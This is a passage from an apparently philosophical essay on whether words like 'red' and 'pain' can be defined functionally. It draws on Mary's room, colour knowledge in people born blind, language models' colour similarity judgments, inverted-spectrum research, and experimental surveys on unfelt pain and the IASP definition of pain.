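Ball objects that "mastery" covers a mixed set of skills, such as recognising things and drawing inferences, and that such a set cannot explain a discovery as striking as Mary's. Yousofipour adds that the reply works against the physicalists who use it. Suppose Mary masters the concept and still knows all the physical facts. If physicalism is true and she had lacked only mastery, she should now be able to deduce from those facts what seeing red is like. If she still can't, her lack of mastery did not explain why she couldn't before.

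These objections matter more to the defence of physicalism than to the meaning of phenomenal terms. A defender of inward pointing needs only one of the skills in Ball's collection to be impossible to acquire from a description. Mary also differs from Burge's patient in a way that favours inward pointing. A doctor could correct the patient in one sentence, but Mary has already read every sentence that could help her. If she still has to defer to other people about what seeing red is like, they know less science than she does, and their obvious advantage is that they have seen red.

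An analytic functionalist would say that Mary does not need to defer, because she is the expert on the causal role. Deference therefore does little to support functional definition. It shows that a person can refer to an experience they have never had, but it relies on someone else's understanding and leaves open what that understanding consists of.

Yousofipour's own answer to Ball and Tye uses Chalmers's four concepts. Mary can borrow the community-relational concept red_C, but she can't borrow the pure concept R, because the experience is part of R. This answer assumes an account of R that Ball and Tye would reject. But it fits Chalmers's suggestion that "red experience" expresses red_C. If he is right, Mary understands the English phrase before she leaves her room, and the dispute is about a way of thinking that the phrase may not express.

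Real experts can still be surprised by a new experience. According to King's College London, the Berkeley researcher Austin Roorda described a "wow" experience on seeing olo, a colour his team produces by stimulating selected receptors in the eye with laser light. Roorda knew far more about the stimulus than most people, but he did not know everything about his brain, and people can be thrilled by things they fully expected.

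### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People born blind learn colour words without seeing colours. John Locke thought they might pick up arbitrary facts, such as which flowers are yellow, but would not understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people born blind know about what animals look like, comparing 20 of them with two sighted groups of 20 and 35 people. Inverse reported that participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out.

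The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done well on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from other things they know, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. In a reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the blind participants may have done badly on colour because what they heard did not contain the information.

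Even where blind and sighted participants broadly agreed, they sometimes differed in detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that, in the same study, both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. The paper also describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them.

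Blind people are better at judging an object's colour when they can work it out from the colour's purpose. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy tale book, which benefits from many colours, and an instruction manual, which doesn't. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about the ranking.

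Separate participants had rated how much having many colours helps each object serve its function. These ratings predicted the answers of blind and sighted people about equally well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours get a child's attention. A sighted participant mentioned the colourful books they owned. Hauptman and colleagues also cite evidence that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are similar, and that both think two strawberries are more likely than two cars to be the same colour. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes related work from the same university, in which blind and sighted people gave similar explanations of why things have their colours.

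So Locke was wrong if he meant that blind people could only memorise facts about colour. But the tests concern the colours of objects, their relations and their purposes, which one would expect a description to convey. None tests whether a person knows what red looks like. Such a test is hard to design because a blind participant could have learned any answer from other people's words.

Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain imaging to compare the brain basis of colour knowledge in sighted people and people blind from birth or an early age. *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023) summarises their finding that an area towards the back of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, represents the colours of objects only in sighted people, while an area near the front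 of the temporal lobe does so in both groups.

Sighted people therefore seem to have colour knowledge in a form that people born blind lack. This fits the idea that seeing a colour adds something to a person's concept of it. But two people can store knowledge differently and still mean the same thing by a word. For example, someone who knows a city from walking around it and someone who knows it from a map can both mean the same city by its name.

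### Sensory judgments of language models

Blind people can draw on touch, hearing and other sensations when they think about colour. A language model trained only on text has none of these, so its answers give a better idea of how much description alone can convey. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compare the problem to that of explorers who reach a distant planet, find only the written archive of a vanished species, and try to work out how its members perceived the world.

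Marjieh and colleagues asked three of OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar the two stimuli in each pair were. For colours, they gave each model two hexadecimal codes, such as #FF0000 for bright red, and asked for a rating between 0 and 1. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human data.

| Domain | Model | Correlation with human judgments |
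|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because the human raters agreed with one another at only 0.46. When the researchers plotted GPT-4's colour ratings so that similar colours lay close together, the points formed the colour wheel. GPT-4 also named the same colour codes differently in English and Russian, as speakers of those languages do, since Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue.

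Marjieh and colleagues attribute GPT-4's improvement over the older models to its richer training on text. Its training also included images, which could have helped it with colour, but it improved by about as much for pitch and taste. A model might also get a fairly good score on colour by calculating with the colour codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. The human data on colour and taste had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them, but the data on pitch and consonants were new.

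Later studies also found broad agreement between people and models, with some odd exceptions. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compares human and model ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, though GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), people and AI models chose colours to go with words. They agreed on green for "asparagus" and red for "fire", but people chose red for both "apple" and "blood", while the models chose blue for "apple" and brown for "blood".

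Hauptman and colleagues gave their task about objects to a text-only version of GPT-4, whose estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. When they asked it to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, its answer began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Text contains facts about what people experience and the phrases they use to report it, so a model can learn both.

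Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much a reader could learn about perception from language, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4. Even these older results make it hard to maintain that someone must see colours to learn how colours are related. A defender of inward pointing can accept this, since R was not meant to be a concept of relations. An analytic functionalist can say that relations to stimuli, behaviour and other experiences are all there is to learn. To decide between them, we need to know whether two people could share all these relations but have different experiences.

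### Inverted spectra

The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, describes a thought experiment going back to Locke in which two people's colour experiences are inverted relative to each other, like those of Mary and Inverted Mary. Both have learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", so neither can discover the difference by talking to the other.

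Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, uses the case to state a problem for functionalism as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The mental is functional.
2. Qualia are mental.
3. Qualia are not functional.

The inverted spectrum supports the third claim. Two drivers stop at the same light, call it "red" and agree that it matches a fire engine and not the green light below it. Their experiences seem to play the same causal role, yet it seems possible that the experiences differ in quality. If so, no description of the role can single out the quality either driver has in mind when looking at the light.

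Inversion is easier to imagine for colours than for pain. It makes sense to wonder whether your red is like my green, but much less sense to wonder whether burning your hand feels to you the way sinking into a warm bath feels to me. Wanting pain to stop is part of what it feels like. So a functional definition could be right for "pain", or for much of what it means, even if none is right for "looks red".

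Nida-Rümelin argues from the genetics of colour blindness that a few people may really have inverted colour vision. Two of the eye's three kinds of colour receptor, or cones, normally contain different pigments, one more sensitive to long wavelengths and the other to medium ones. In one type of red-green colour blindness, the long-wave cones contain the medium-wave pigment, and in another, the medium-wave cones contain the long-wave pigment. On the genetic model Nida-Rümelin used, some people inherit both changes, so their two pigments are swapped.

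These people could distinguish red from green, since they still have both pigments in separate cones. But each kind of cone would respond to light as the other normally does. If the rest of the visual system is normal, a tomato would produce in them the brain activity that grass produces in other people. They would still learn to call the tomato "red", and an ordinary test for colour blindness would reveal nothing unusual.

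*Color Blind?* (Irving, 2026) reports research by Japanese biochemists showing that the two pigments are so alike that only three amino acids separate red from green vision. This makes swapped pigments easier to imagine, but Nida-Rümelin's argument also assumes that the brain distinguishes the two kinds of cone by something other than their pigments. If the brain instead learns which cones are which from how they respond to light, people with swapped pigments may see colours as everyone else does.

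Lewis's theory could allow for a few inverted people, in whom tomatoes cause the state that grass causes in most of the population. He could call that state a sensation of green, just as he says that the madman is in pain. He could not say the same of Inverted Mary's community, where everyone is inverted. There, the state that tomatoes cause occupies the role of the sensation of red, so on his definition it is that sensation, but Chalmers insists that it has phenomenal greenness.

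### Defining a quality by its place among others

A functionalist can respond by adding detail to the role. Pink is more like red than like yellow, for instance, and such similarities might give every quality its own place among the colours. If no other colour had the same set of relations as red, describing those relations would distinguish red from green.

Rapaport compares qualia with numbers to show how such a definition could work. The axioms for the natural numbers describe a sequence with a first member in which every member has a successor. Various collections of sets satisfy these axioms, and each contains a set that plays the role of 3. Rapaport suggests that various physical states could likewise play the role of red in the mental life of a person or a computer. The comparison shows that a word can get a definite meaning from a place in a structure. But it also implies that different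 things can occupy that place, and Rapaport allows that his red might be someone else's green.

Whether a structure gives each quality its own place depends on how symmetrical the structure is. Suppose someone has only three colour experiences and rates how different each pair is, with higher numbers for greater differences. The table shows three possible sets of ratings. A "relabelling" is any way of assigning the names "red", "yellow" and "green" to the three experiences, including the original assignment.

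| Structure | Red and yellow | Yellow and green | Red and green | Relabellings that leave the ratings unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully symmetrical | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Partly symmetrical | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Asymmetrical | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If every pair differs by 2, the ratings do not distinguish the three experiences, and the names can be assigned in any order. In the partly symmetrical structure, only yellow differs by 2 from both of the others. Red and green can still be swapped without changing any rating, so a person with those two experiences inverted would give the same answers. In the asymmetrical structure, red and yellow differ by 2, red and green by 3, and yellow and green by 1. Swapping red and green would change the rating for red and yellow from 2 to 1.

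With d for the difference between two experiences, we could then use Lewis's method to define all three words at once:

> ⟨red, yellow, green⟩ = the one triple ⟨x, y, z⟩ such that d(x, y) = 2, d(y, z) = 1 and d(x, z) = 3

Human colour experience seems to be asymmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so a person whose yellow and blue had simply changed places would give unusual answers when comparing colours for lightness. Asymmetries like this make it harder to describe an inversion that nobody could detect.

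But an asymmetrical structure distinguishes its members only from each other. Three sounds could also differ by 2, 1 and 3, and then the definition would fit them as well as it fits the colours. We can exclude the sounds by adding that x, y and z are colour experiences, but then we need to explain "colour experience", perhaps in terms of eyes and light. Even then, there could be creatures whose eyes give them a family of qualities unlike any of ours, arranged in the same way. Such qualities are the content that Schlick thought nobody could communicate.

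### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether people's colour judgments share enough asymmetry to identify individual colours. Researchers usually compare two people's similarity judgments by assuming that "red" for one corresponds to "red" for the other. The inverted spectrum calls that assumption into question, so Kawakita and colleagues compared the judgments without it.

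The researchers asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people who reported being colour-blind to rate how different pairs of colours looked. An online test supported the reports of colour blindness. The pairs came from a set of 93 colours, and each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers combined ratings from groups of 128 people and estimated one structure for each group.

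A computer then received two tables of differences with the names of the colours removed. Its task was to match the 93 items in one table with those in the other so that corresponding pairs had similar differences. If D holds the differences for one group and D′ those for the other, the method looks for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

> Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Γᵢₖ is how strongly the method matches item i in the first table with item k in the second. The sum is large if the method matches two similar items with two dissimilar ones. The researchers restored the names only afterwards, to count how many colours the computer had matched with themselves. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups of each kind.

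| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Groups with the same kind of colour vision therefore had structures similar enough for the computer to match most colours at least approximately. It mostly failed to match typical groups with colour-blind ones, although an ordinary comparison using the names gave a fairly high correlation of 0.66 in one example. This is probably because greenish and reddish colours lay close together for the colour-blind participants and far apart for the others.

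The results count against one simple version of the inverted spectrum. If colour structure were symmetrical between red and green, the computer would have been as likely to match red with green as with red. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025) found similar colour structures in children and adults in Japan and China, using a task that did not rely on verbal descriptions. This makes it less likely that people's ratings agree only because they have learned the same ways of talking about colour.

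However, these are averages, so a few people with swapped pigments in a group of 128 would hardly affect the result. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person to compare individuals reliably, and the University of Tokyo (2025) says that it is impossible at present to tell whether we see colours the same way. Even individual comparisons would not reveal people like those Nida-Rümelin describes if a swap of pigments left all their similarity judgments unchanged.

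A language model can also produce the structure. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate all the pairs of the same 93 colours from their codes. The alignment method matched 91.4% of GPT-4's colours with those of people with typical vision, compared with 11.8% for GPT-3.5. Two standard formulas for calculating colour differences reached 4.3% and 5.4%, so GPT-4 was not simply applying either formula to the codes. GPT-4's score was higher than the scores for pairs of human groups, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is more like people than they are like each other, because the comparison used the average of all 426 people and a complete set of ratings from GPT-4.

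Ordinary descriptions may preserve less detail than GPT-4's ratings did. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) used the same method to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions of them. The structure of the judgments matched that of the descriptions for broad categories, but not for individual images.

Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They use GPT-4, which they do not claim has colour experiences, to illustrate why a match is not sufficient. Allen makes the same point against news reports that took the human results as strong evidence that people share the same colour experiences.

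The example of GPT-4 shows that similar judgments don't guarantee similar experiences. It is less effective against the view that a quality is nothing more than its place in a structure of experiences, because a defender of that view can say that GPT-4, if it has no experiences, has only a structure of ratings. To refute the view, we would need two sets of experiences with the same structure but different qualities. We can describe such a case but don't know how to recognise one. Brain measurements have the same limitation. *Science News* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity while 15 people looked at reds, greens and yellows. The activity was similar enough across people to predict which colour a person was seeing, but Bartels says this cannot answer the question of how it feels to see red.

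If a quality is only its place in a structure, and each place depends on all the others, then a difference in one part of the structure changes every quality. A person who confuses reds with greens would therefore also experience blue differently from people with typical vision. Perhaps they do, but it seems odd that confusing reds with greens should be enough to prove it. A theorist could avoid this result by letting only some relations define each quality, but would then have to say which ones.

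The matching method also suggests that a structural description could help Mary find out which of her new experiences other people call "red". Suppose she leaves her room and finds 93 coloured cards without names. She could compare the cards, work out how different they look to her, and match the results with the tables in her books. If her vision is typical, she could probably identify the red ones without asking anyone. She could do this only after seeing the cards, because in her room she had the tables but no experiences to match with them.

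A structural definition of the public phrase "looks red" would have to mention the structure typical of the speaker's community, not just the speaker's own. Red-green colour blindness affects about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, and these people learn to name colours from the speakers around them. A colour-blind man who says that a brown coat looks red to most people is mistaken about how it looks to them, rather than using the phrase with a private meaning. Like Burge's patient, he shares a word with people who can correct him.

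## How ordinary speakers use pain and consciousness words

If a definition gives the meaning of "pain", people who understand the word should apply it roughly as the definition implies. Philosophers often rely on this. Lewis's evidence for his functional definition was that everyday platitudes about pain sound analytic, and Kripke appealed to what we would count as pain in imagined cases. Reuter and Sytsma (2018) recount in *Unfelt pain* that the philosopher Christopher Hill asked some people about an injured soldier who says he feels nothing. Hill asked whether the soldier might really have a severe pain that a fault in his brain keeps out of consciousness, and they were all inclined to dismiss this as absurd. Experimental philosophers have since asked larger groups such questions and often got different answers.

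### Seeing red and feeling pain

Philosophers usually put seeing red and feeling pain in one category, because there is something it is like to experience each. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz argued that ordinary people recognise this category too. Their participants found it natural to say that a company wants or intends something, but odd to say that it feels upset. According to *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022), this result did not hold up in studies with better-balanced designs.

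*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009) reached the opposite conclusion. Sytsma and Machery asked people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Most philosophers denied that Jimmy could see red or feel pain. People with little or no philosophical training also tended to deny that it felt pain, but they generally agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that if the philosophers' category of subjective experience were obvious to anyone who has experiences, untrained people would have treated the two states alike. They suggested that these people distinguish states that are pleasant or unpleasant from states that are neither.

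Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols objected that "Jimmy saw red" may have been the only way participants had to say that the robot detected the colour. They gave people a list of statements that included both "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 7 of 25 participants (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of 28 (57%) chose the matching statement about Timmy, a human who did the same task.

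Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, noticed that in these results only half of the participants said that Timmy detected green, although he is a normal person who has just picked out a green box. The list of statements may have discouraged people from choosing true ones. When Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people, 42% of those who read about the robot said that it saw blue. In a further study with 100 people, he changed the statement to "Jimmy saw the blue box", and slightly more than half chose it.

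Roughly half of untrained speakers will say that a simple robot sees a colour, though the proportion depends on what other answers they can give. We still don't know what they mean by "see". In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extend the robot study across cultures and argue that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, argues that robots are limited test cases and that ordinary people do have a conception of qualia, though a more physical one than philosophers have.

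These results are compatible with Schwitzgebel's definition by example, which relies on learners to find one obvious feature that headaches, colour experiences and dreams share. His learners compare these experiences with things like fingernail growth, while participants in the robot studies judge who or what can have them. Someone could group headaches with colour experiences and still think that a robot is capable of only one of them. People also don't need a general category of experience to use "pain" as a word for a feeling.

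### Pains that nobody feels

Kripke and Lewis disagree about what makes a state pain, but both think that having a pain involves feeling it. Reuter and Sytsma tested whether other people agree, in 17 studies with more than 1,600 English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy. In one story, Sally burns her hand and takes a painkiller. When a doctor presses on the hand, Sally shrugs and says it doesn't hurt. The next morning, after the pill has worn off, the same pressure makes her shout. Participants had to say whether there was a pain in her hand during the first examination, when she felt none. The table shows how many people accepted an unfelt pain in this case and several others.

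| Case or question | Participants | Accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| A badly injured patient absorbed in a film, book or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally, after the painkiller | 67 | 67.2% |
| George Orwell, shot in Spain, before his broken arm began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over | 57 | 70.2% |
| Greg, a soldier who dies before his wound hurts | 97 | 67.0% |
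| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 60.9% |

Greg tells a medic that he feels no pain and dies soon afterwards, so participants could not be assuming that a pain he felt later must have existed earlier. When Reuter and Sytsma repeated this study with 106 people from another website, 63.2% said that Greg had a pain he didn't feel.

Answers to general questions varied with the wording. Of 204 people, 46.1% chose "All pains are felt", the most popular option. But in another group of 106, only 8.5% said that when you have a pain, you feel it all of the time. Reuter and Sytsma suggest that people may understand "All pains are felt" the way they understand "All chefs cook", which is true even though no chef cooks constantly.

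They tentatively conclude that most people think of a pain as a quality of a damaged body part, which its owner may or may not notice. Other studies fit this. In one, 64.5% of participants accepted that a woman on an experimental antidepressant might merely hallucinate a pain in her ankle. In *Where is your pain?*, Kim, Poth and colleagues asked Americans and South Koreans about pains that people feel in one place because of damage in another. Large majorities in both countries located the pain somewhere in the body, and few in the mind.

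If this is how people use the word, Kripke was wrong to think that everything they call pain has a certain feel. They could still have introduced "pain" by attending to what they feel. Someone who explains "red" by pointing at a tomato names a colour that the tomato keeps when nobody is looking. Similarly, someone who attends to a throbbing hand might name something in the hand that continues when a film distracts them and they stop feeling it.

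A functional definition can also allow for unfelt pain. Lewis requires only that most platitudes about pain be true, so a functionalist could give up "pain is a feeling" and say the distracted patient is still in the state that normally causes distress. Armstrong argued that there could be inner states exactly like pains except that nobody is aware of them, and that we would have every reason to call them pains. This account fits Sally's case less well, because the painkiller may have stopped the state itself, not just her awareness of it.

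### Whether "pain" has several meanings

Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, doubt that people have a purely bodily conception of pain. They point out that the studies concern acute pain from a definite injury, while some people with chronic pain feel it all over or in places that change. They also criticise earlier surveys that asked whether a pain is "in the mind", because people may take this to mean that the patient is making it up.

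In pilot work, participants responded to a story about Maya, an ice skater whose wrist swells and bruises after a fall but never hurts. On a scale from 1 ("clearly agree") to 7 ("clearly disagree"), the average response to "Maya had pain from this injury" was 5.79. In another story, conjoined twins have a scrape on a leg they share, and one says it hurts while the other insists it doesn't. The average response to the statement that the second twin has pain was 5.70.

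People tended to say that Greg had a pain and Maya didn't, even though neither injury ever hurt. The difference may come from how the stories present the injuries. Greg's story begins with the fact that soldiers often feel severe pain after a battle, which makes it easy to imagine a pain that he hasn't noticed yet. Maya looks back on the whole episode and says that her wrist didn't hurt even during treatment.

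In *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021) found a similar shift within one group. They asked 69 people to rate their agreement with 60 statements about pain, where 7 meant strong agreement. "All pains hurt" averaged 5.32, but a statement that people distracted from a pain still have it and just don't notice it averaged 5.48. Most participants' overall averages were near the middle of the scale between a bodily and a mental view of pain, though a few people leaned more consistently toward one view.

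Borg and colleagues call the ordinary concept of pain "polyeidic", meaning that it contains many ideas. People can think of pain as a feeling or as a condition of the body, and the situation affects which idea they use. Liu, in *The Polysemy View of Pain*, argues instead that words like "ache" and "hurt" have two related senses, one for a mental state and one for a bodily state, just as "book" can mean a text or a printed copy. On Liu's view, people don't contradict themselves when they agree both that all pains hurt and that an unnoticed pain is still there, because they are using "pain" in different senses. On the polyeidic view, they are using one concept whose parts may conflict.

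If Liu is right, inward pointing and functional definition need not be rival explanations of every use of "pain". The sense that refers to a feeling might get its meaning from attention to experience, while the bodily sense might refer to whatever condition normally produces that feeling.

In *Is Pain Representational?* (2023), Aydede denies that people identify pains with physical disturbances, even when they say that a pain is in a body part. Since 2015, he and Adam Shriver have collected nearly 300 questionnaire responses from pain scientists, clinicians and other health professionals. They found no evidence that these people equate a pain in a body part with a disturbance there. In *What is a pain in a body part?* (2019), Aydede describes a runner whose toe hurts because of a compressed nerve in his lower back. The toe is undamaged and the back doesn't hurt, but doctors still say that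 the pain is in his toe. This is good evidence that a person can have a pain in an undamaged body part, though it leaves open what the pain is.

### Whether pain seems to be more than brain activity

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested whether other people find it obvious, as many philosophers do, that a description of the brain leaves out how pain feels. In the first study, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a certain part of the brain, the dorsal posterior insula, and that where the activity occurs determines whether the pain is throbbing or stabbing. They also read that every sample of water is H2O. Of these participants, 81% agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain is just this activity. The average ratings for pain did not differ significantly from those for water.

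The story could have encouraged people to agree, so Díaz gave some of the 64 participants in a second study less information or none. Agreement remained at 81% and 77% overall, though it was somewhat higher for water than for pain. In a third study, 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them is controversial. Only 47% agreed that the activity fully explains pain, and 57% agreed that pain is just the activity. Some of those who disagreed said pain was more than neural activity, but others thought scientists didn't know enough yet.

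A last study, with 119 people, examined the sources of these doubts. Participants were more likely to think that brain activity could not be the whole story if they thought the science was poor or incomplete, but not if they scored higher on "inward thinking". Díaz takes this as evidence that the doubts do not come from familiarity with conscious experience. But the test of inward thinking used statements about emotional life, such as finding it useful to examine one's feelings when solving personal problems, so a person could score highly without ever attending closely to what a toothache is like.

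These results fit the view that ordinary people do not think of pain as nonphysical unless something prompts them to. They don't count against inward pointing, because many physicalists think people pick out pain by attending to it and that what they pick out is a brain state. The results fit poorly with the idea that people have a firm theory that pains are qualities of damaged body parts, since most participants were willing to say the feeling of pain is activity in the brain, even if many speakers would also say there is a pain in Sally's hand.

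### Whether surveys can tell us about meaning

A critic could say that these surveys measure people's beliefs about pain, not the meaning of the word. Burge's patient understands "arthritis" well enough to have false beliefs about arthritis, and people who think Greg had a pain may likewise understand the word "pain" but have a bad theory of pain. Aydede adds that researchers can get support for either conception by choosing suitable stories and questions. He thinks the two conceptions are compatible, but that surveys alone cannot show how, so philosophers have to work it out.

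Reuter and Sytsma point out that their main cases come from the philosophers they criticise. Hill treated his informants' reactions as evidence about the ordinary concept, so he can't dismiss other people's reactions as mere beliefs.

The critic's objection is also weaker when a survey is used to challenge a definition than when it is used to support one. If "all pains are felt" were analytic, as "all bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to be, an unfelt pain should sound contradictory to competent speakers. If most of them accept that a pain can be unfelt, either they have understood the question differently or the sentence is not analytic, at least in the sense of "pain" they are using. But agreement with a sentence is weak evidence that it is analytic, since nearly everyone agrees that the sun is hot even though being hot is not part of what "sun" means.

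A functionalist could add that people may follow a definition they can't state, as Lewis thought they do with rules of grammar. Linguists test such rules by asking speakers whether sentences sound right, not by asking for the rules themselves. On this approach, people's judgments about Sally and Maya are better evidence of the definition than their opinions about whether all pains hurt. A functionalist then has to find a definition, or a pair of senses, that explains why people judge such similar cases differently.

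### How children learn pain words

Reuter has also argued from child development that pain words are not at first words for inner experiences. As Borg and colleagues describe the argument, young children can genuinely report pain, but until about the age of four they cannot reason about mental states or report on them by introspection. Borg and colleagues think the evidence is less decisive, because in experiments that track where very young children look, the children seem to take account of other people's false beliefs.

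Even if Reuter is right about the age, the argument doesn't rule out inward pointing. A toddler can attend to the colour of a ball without having the concept of colour, and she might likewise attend to a feeling in her knee without having the concept of a mental state. In that case, she would pick out the pain by how it feels before she could classify it as an experience.

Children also have to learn to use "hurt" in cases that differ from a grazed knee. A child with earache has no wound to show, but adults accept that her ear hurts. She may also find a bruise that doesn't hurt. Such cases would teach her that visible damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for something to hurt. They would teach her less about the difference between the feeling and its effects, because a child with earache usually cries and wants comfort, just as she would with a grazed knee.

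### Pain that does not bother the patient

In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, often associated with damage to the insula, patients seem to feel pain without its usual effects. They say that a pinprick or a burn is painful, but they don't mind it. They may not try to pull away, and some even smile.

Patients with asymbolia call what they feel "pain", and so do the clinicians who named the condition. Borg and colleagues think ordinary speakers also accept that a pain may not move someone to act, and they give asymbolia as an example. Reuter and Sytsma found that 90.2% of 51 people thought someone could have a pain that doesn't hurt for a period of time. But these people may have been thinking of pains that go unnoticed, whereas patients with asymbolia notice their pains but are indifferent to them.

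The official definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain seems to imply a different answer, because it requires pain to be unpleasant. In the note to its earlier definition, the association wrote that experiences like pricking, which resemble pain but are not unpleasant, "should not be called pain". By this standard, a patient with asymbolia who doesn't find a burn at all unpleasant is not in pain.

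Defenders of inward pointing may take the patients' reports to show that people recognise pain by its feel even when it has lost its usual effects. But unpleasantness is arguably part of how pain feels. If so, the patients' experience has lost part of its feel as well as part of its role, and they may be using a word they learned before their illness for something only partly like what they used to feel. Lewis could also count their experience as pain, as he did with his madman, provided the same state has the usual effects in most people. Asymbolia is therefore a problem mainly for definitions that require every pain to be unpleasant or to make the person want it to stop.

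In chronic pain without detectable damage, the feeling and the distress remain but the usual cause is missing. According to the earlier note, if people regard their experience as pain and report it in the same way as pain from tissue damage, others, including clinicians, should accept it as pain. This counts against requiring damage for pain, but it doesn't show that the feeling matters more than pain's usual role, since the patient's state still plays most of it.

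### The pain scientists' definition

The International Association for the Study of Pain's revised definition of 2020, which Borg and colleagues quote, still calls pain an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". Either the experience is one that goes with damage to the body's tissue, actual or potential, or it resembles such an experience. Anyone could learn some of this description from a book, but part of it relies on readers knowing what injuries feel like.

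| Part of the definition | What a reader could learn from the description | What the reader's own experience may add |
|---|---|---|
| "experience" | Pain is not the injury itself | An idea of what having an experience is like |
| "unpleasant" | People usually dislike pain and try to avoid it | How it feels when something is unpleasant |
| "sensory and emotional" | Pain involves both sensation and emotion | Which sensations and emotions these are |
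| "associated with" tissue damage | The usual cause of pain | Little, since this is a fact about bodies |
| "resembling" that experience | Someone can be in pain without any damage | In what way the two experiences are alike |

The definition of pain as an unpleasant experience associated with tissue damage is too broad. A healing wound can itch badly, and the itch fits this definition, but people don't usually call it pain. Most readers won't be misled, because they know how an itch differs from a pain. Someone born unable to feel pain could understand every word of the definition and still not know why an itch doesn't count as pain.

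Like Smart's topic-neutral analysis, the clause about resemblance doesn't specify in what respect the experiences must be alike. Most readers will assume that they must feel alike. The earlier note supports this reading, since it said that some unpleasant abnormal sensations may not be pain because they lack pain's "usual sensory qualities". It did not describe those qualities.

A functionalist could fill the gap with the effects of an experience. Pain makes people protect the sore place and an itch makes them scratch it, so an experience might resemble the pain of an injury by making people guard a part of the body. This would separate most pains from most itches without relying on the reader's experience. But it would be hard to apply to a headache, which people can recognise as pain even when they can do nothing to protect their head.

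The earlier definition also included experiences that people describe "in terms of such damage", as when someone says that a headache feels like a nail going in. The revised wording replaces this with experiences that resemble that of an injury, so a baby's experience can count as pain even though the baby can't describe it. Doctors and parents have to judge the resemblance from the baby's crying, its facial expression and what has happened to its body.

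## Whether experience is private and phenomenal by definition

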